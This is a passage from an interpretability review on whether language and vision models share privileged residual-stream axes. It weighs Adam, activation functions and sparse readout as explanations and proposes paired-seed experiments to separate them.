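These experiments are convincing evidence that Adam can give a residual stream special axes. They don't show that two models share those axes, because kurtosis is measured on one model at a time. Adam treats all orderings of the coordinates alike, so there is no obvious reason why it would put the same features on single axes in both models.

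De Varda and colleagues suggest that MLP neurons that recur across models could make residual coordinates recur too. Adam separately scales each weight that connects an MLP neuron to a residual coordinate. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may take on their tuning, and it would then recur in other models if those neurons do. This would fit the small native advantage, because only a few per cent of MLP neurons clearly recur. Nobody has yet tested whether the coordinates with the largest advantage are the ones that recurring neurons feed.

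Bird's networks developed special axes without Adam, so Adam is not necessary for them. Adam may also not be enough to produce shared axes. Researchers usually train vision transformers with Adam or a close variant, and the class tokens of these models showed no shared axes.

### Sparse readout

If later computation can read a feature from a few units, other features are less likely to interfere with it. This could help a network represent many features at once and let training change one function without damaging another. Two networks that need the same features and concentrate each on a few units should develop some of the same units. Unlike explanations based on the activation function or the optimiser, this one specifies what ends up on the axes.

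In language models, the evidence comes from de Varda and colleagues, who predicted linguistic features from native coordinates and found that the weights were uneven. They fitted the weights by ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, and measured the unevenness by kurtosis. They first gave every coordinate the same variance, so the result does not simply reflect coordinates with large values. In all 12 models, the typical kurtosis was above the range for ten random rotations, although some individual layers fell within it.

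Ridge regression does not itself favour uneven weights. If a rotation Q turns the responses X into XQ, the weights $Q^\top w$ make the same predictions as w did before, and

$$\|Q^\top w\|^2=\|w\|^2,$$

so the penalty is the same too. The unevenness must therefore come from how the model arranges its responses.

The same equation weakens the case for sparse readout as an explanation. The usual penalty on weights during training is also a sum of squares, and the first operation on the residual stream is essentially linear, so a spread-out readout incurs no larger penalty than a concentrated one. Only a pressure that depends on the axes would favor sparse readouts. In brains, wiring length provides such a pressure. In language models, Adam might produce both the special axes and the uneven weights, in which case sparse readout would result from the training method rather than cause the shared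 axes.

The regression weights also describe the researchers' readout, and the model's next layer may use the features differently. De Varda and colleagues note that they did not test whether sparse readouts reduce interference.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of the experiments on causes examine one network at a time. To explain shared axes, researchers need to repeat these experiments on pairs of networks with different random seeds and measure how much the matching score falls after a rotation.

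Bird's design would be a good way to test whether the activation function causes networks to share axes. Two networks could apply their nonlinear step along the same set of rotated axes and be trained with an optimiser that favours no axes. If the activation function is responsible, the matching score should be highest on the rotated axes rather than on the units. Repeating the experiment with Adam would make the two possible causes favour different axes, because Adam would still favour the coordinates of the weights.

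Contravariance also depends on the activation function, so a test of it must change only the task. Researchers could train networks to sort the same photographs into 10, 100 or 1,000 categories, with the same architecture, optimiser and number of steps. If harder tasks force units to match, the native advantage should grow with the number of categories. The gains were smaller on CIFAR100 than on ImageNet, which fits this prediction, but the images differed as well as the task. Researchers could also measure the native advantage every few hundred steps during the first epoch to see whether units match as early as the geometry does.

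The most direct test of Adam's role is to train pairs of language models to the same loss, some pairs with Adam and others with an optimiser that favours no axes. If the native advantage in the residual stream remains without Adam, it must have another cause. For large models, Muon would be a more practical alternative to Adam than gradient descent, but the usual recipes still train the word embeddings with Adam. Because these embeddings write directly to the residual stream, a clean test would have to replace Adam there too.

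Researchers could test the sparse-readout explanation by changing the penalty on the weights that read from a layer. Penalizing the sum of their absolute values depends on the axes and favours concentrated readouts, while penalizing the sum of their squares does neither. If concentrated readouts lead networks to share axes, the first penalty should increase the native advantage and the second should not. Without any new training, researchers could also take the coordinates with the most weight for a feature in one existing model and check whether their best matches in another model also carry the most weight for that feature.
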